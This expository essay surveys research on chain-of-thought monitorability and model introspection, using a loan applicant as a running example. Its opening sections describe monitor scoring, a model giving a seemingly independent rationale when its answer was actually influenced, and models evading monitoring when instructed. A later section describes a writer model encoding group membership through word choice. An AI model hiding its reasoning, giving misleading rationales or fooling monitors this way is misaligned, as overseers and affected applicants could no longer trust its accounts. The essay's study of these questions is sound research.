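OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported fairly reassuring results on earlier models. Models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and training at the scale of the time didn't appear to make them much harder to monitor. Developers could also run a smaller model for longer to get similar ability and a more informative chain of thought. This required extra computing power, which OpenAI called a monitorability tax.

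OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes from tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In each test, Astra did a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a monitor that answered a question about what Astra had done. Some tests resembled the hint experiment. The researchers changed something in the task, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced Astra's answer.

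The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

When the monitor could see only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length. This fits the argument about serial steps. If a more capable model can do more in a single run, it needs to write out its reasoning on fewer tasks.

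Length doesn't explain everything. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly independent rationale. This would be worse for an applicant than no explanation, since she would have no reason to doubt it. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions were more likely than its predecessor's to cite the change, and monitors that saw only its actions and answers did better overall.

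OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly. The answer needed only a remembered fact and plainly didn't come from that text.

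When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. If that holds up, Astra still needs to think out loud on hard tasks, even though it has much more control over how the text reads. OpenAI writes that it won't accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved.

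### Training a model to describe its own computations

A developer could also train a model to describe itself accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the results of experiments on a model as the correct answers for this training. In one task, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a short hint, such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded any change in the answer. They trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

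The trained copy got both parts right on 83.4% of new questions. Qwen3-8B without this training got both right on 8.9%, and it rarely predicted a change, though about half the answers had changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B, got 58.1% right.

Li and colleagues also gave the models a harder task. They took the internal state that Qwen3-8B produced for a sentence about Rome, inserted it into the computation for a similar sentence about Paris, and trained models to predict the effect on the output. The copy of Qwen3-8B was right 64.0% of the time, Llama 54.1% and the untrained model 5.0%.

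They see the advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn about its own workings in a way that other models can't. The comparison with Llama is a sensible control, and it shows that an outsider can get more than half the hint predictions right. The remaining 25 points needn't all come from introspection, because a copy of Qwen3-8B can find out what Qwen3-8B would say without the hint by answering the question itself, which takes no knowledge of how either works.

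Similarity between models may also explain much of the advantage of self-report in other experiments. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of judgments about language in which similarity largely accounted for the apparent benefit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but isn't universal or reliable.

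A refused applicant needs a correct explanation, even if an outsider could have written it. The greater problem for her is that a trained account may be accurate on every test case and still not depend on what it describes. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes this concern about self-reports in general. Suppose engineers train a lender's model to report how many missed payments it used in a decision. The model could learn to read that number from its internal state, or it could learn to recount the payments listed in the application. The two methods give different reports only when the decision uses a wrong count, which is when the applicant most needs to know.

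*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training produces such reports, and that changing the model's internal state during training can fix the problem. In the lender's case, engineers would leave the application alone, change the internal count from two to one, and reward the report only if it also changed to one. A model that recounted the payments in the application would still report two and get no reward. The paper tested simple internal signals whose causes the researchers could easily verify, so it is an open question whether this training works for something as complicated as a lender's aims.

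Li and colleagues write that anyone using a model's self-descriptions for important decisions must check them against more rigorous methods. Their training method also carries over any mistakes in the experiments that supply the correct answers.

### Planting a thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states without being trained to. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. This left a list of numbers that represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the numbers to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

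At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. For a trial to count, the model had to report noticing something before it wrote the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no", and the injections didn't make it more likely to answer "yes".

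In one odd failure, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual but didn't mention injections, its answers suggested that it had noticed the concept in only 2 of 50 trials. He also warns that models may invent other details in their reports, such as how an injected thought feels.

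Another of his experiments comes closer to asking for a reason. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account depended on its earlier internal state, as a faithful account should, but was still false because Lindsey had put the word there. A model can correctly detect what it was representing and still be wrong about what that representation caused.

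Later studies confirm that models can detect injections but disagree about what this ability is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in open-weight models and traced it to parts that normally produce the answer "no". An injection activates other features, which suppress these parts. Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery. Suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. If one run in 100 contained an injection, about 92% of the modified model's reports of injections would be false alarms.

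*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with extra controls and still found some evidence of introspection. But the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the models could detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying what it was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving a large Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas such information helped a Qwen model.

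The models may therefore be detecting an anomaly rather than observing their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises this possibility, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal state from a change to their input. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the idea that models can introspect. It describes experiments that changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports the change and where it says the change occurred.

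An alarm for unusual states would be useful, but explaining an ordinary decision requires reporting ordinary states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows that a model can have a state that affects its behaviour, and be able to learn to report it, without mentioning it when asked. The researchers injected a state representing pain, which changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error. But when they asked a model without this training about the state in various ways, it almost never reported it more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

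### Making the stated reasons do the work

Engineers could ensure that a model's account matches its decision by making the decision depend on the account. Young describes an existing method, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and running the program gives the answer. For a loan, the model might read an applicant's letters and write "2 × 4 − 3 × 1 + 1 ≥ 5", and a calculator would then approve her, so we would know that the formula determined the decision. But Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that people can't put into symbols.

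To get reasons in ordinary language, the lender could use two models, a writer and a decider. The writer reads the application and writes out the reasons for and against a loan, and the decider makes the decision from that statement alone. Any difference between two decisions must then come from a difference between the statements or from randomness in the decider.

When one model writes a statement of reasons and another uses it to make a decision, the words may not mean the same to the decider as they do to people. If a lender trains the two models together, the writer could learn to put "steady job" for applicants in the north and "stable job" for those in the south, and the decider could learn to refuse the second group. Concept bottlenecks have the same leakage problem. To guard against it, the lender could keep the decider fixed while the writer trains, or have a third model reword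 each statement before the decider reads it. The lender can also test whether the decision stays the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning, as it should. Training also mustn't reward statements for sounding fair. Training a writer to convince a weaker checker, as in the prover-verifier experiments, could make its statements easier to check but wouldn't show why it wrote them.

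The statements also have to be true. Engineers can easily check some claims, such as the number of missed payments, against the application. Others, such as "her income looks unreliable", report the writer's assessment. For these, engineers would have to change the internal state behind the assessment and confirm that the statement changes with it, as in the training that makes reports depend on the state they describe.

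Even then, the writer can include some facts and leave out others. It might list every late payment for applicants in the south but omit a few for those in the north. Each statement would be accurate and the decider would follow it exactly, but some decisions would still depend on the address. To catch this, an auditor would have to change only the address on an application and see whether the writer gives different reasons.
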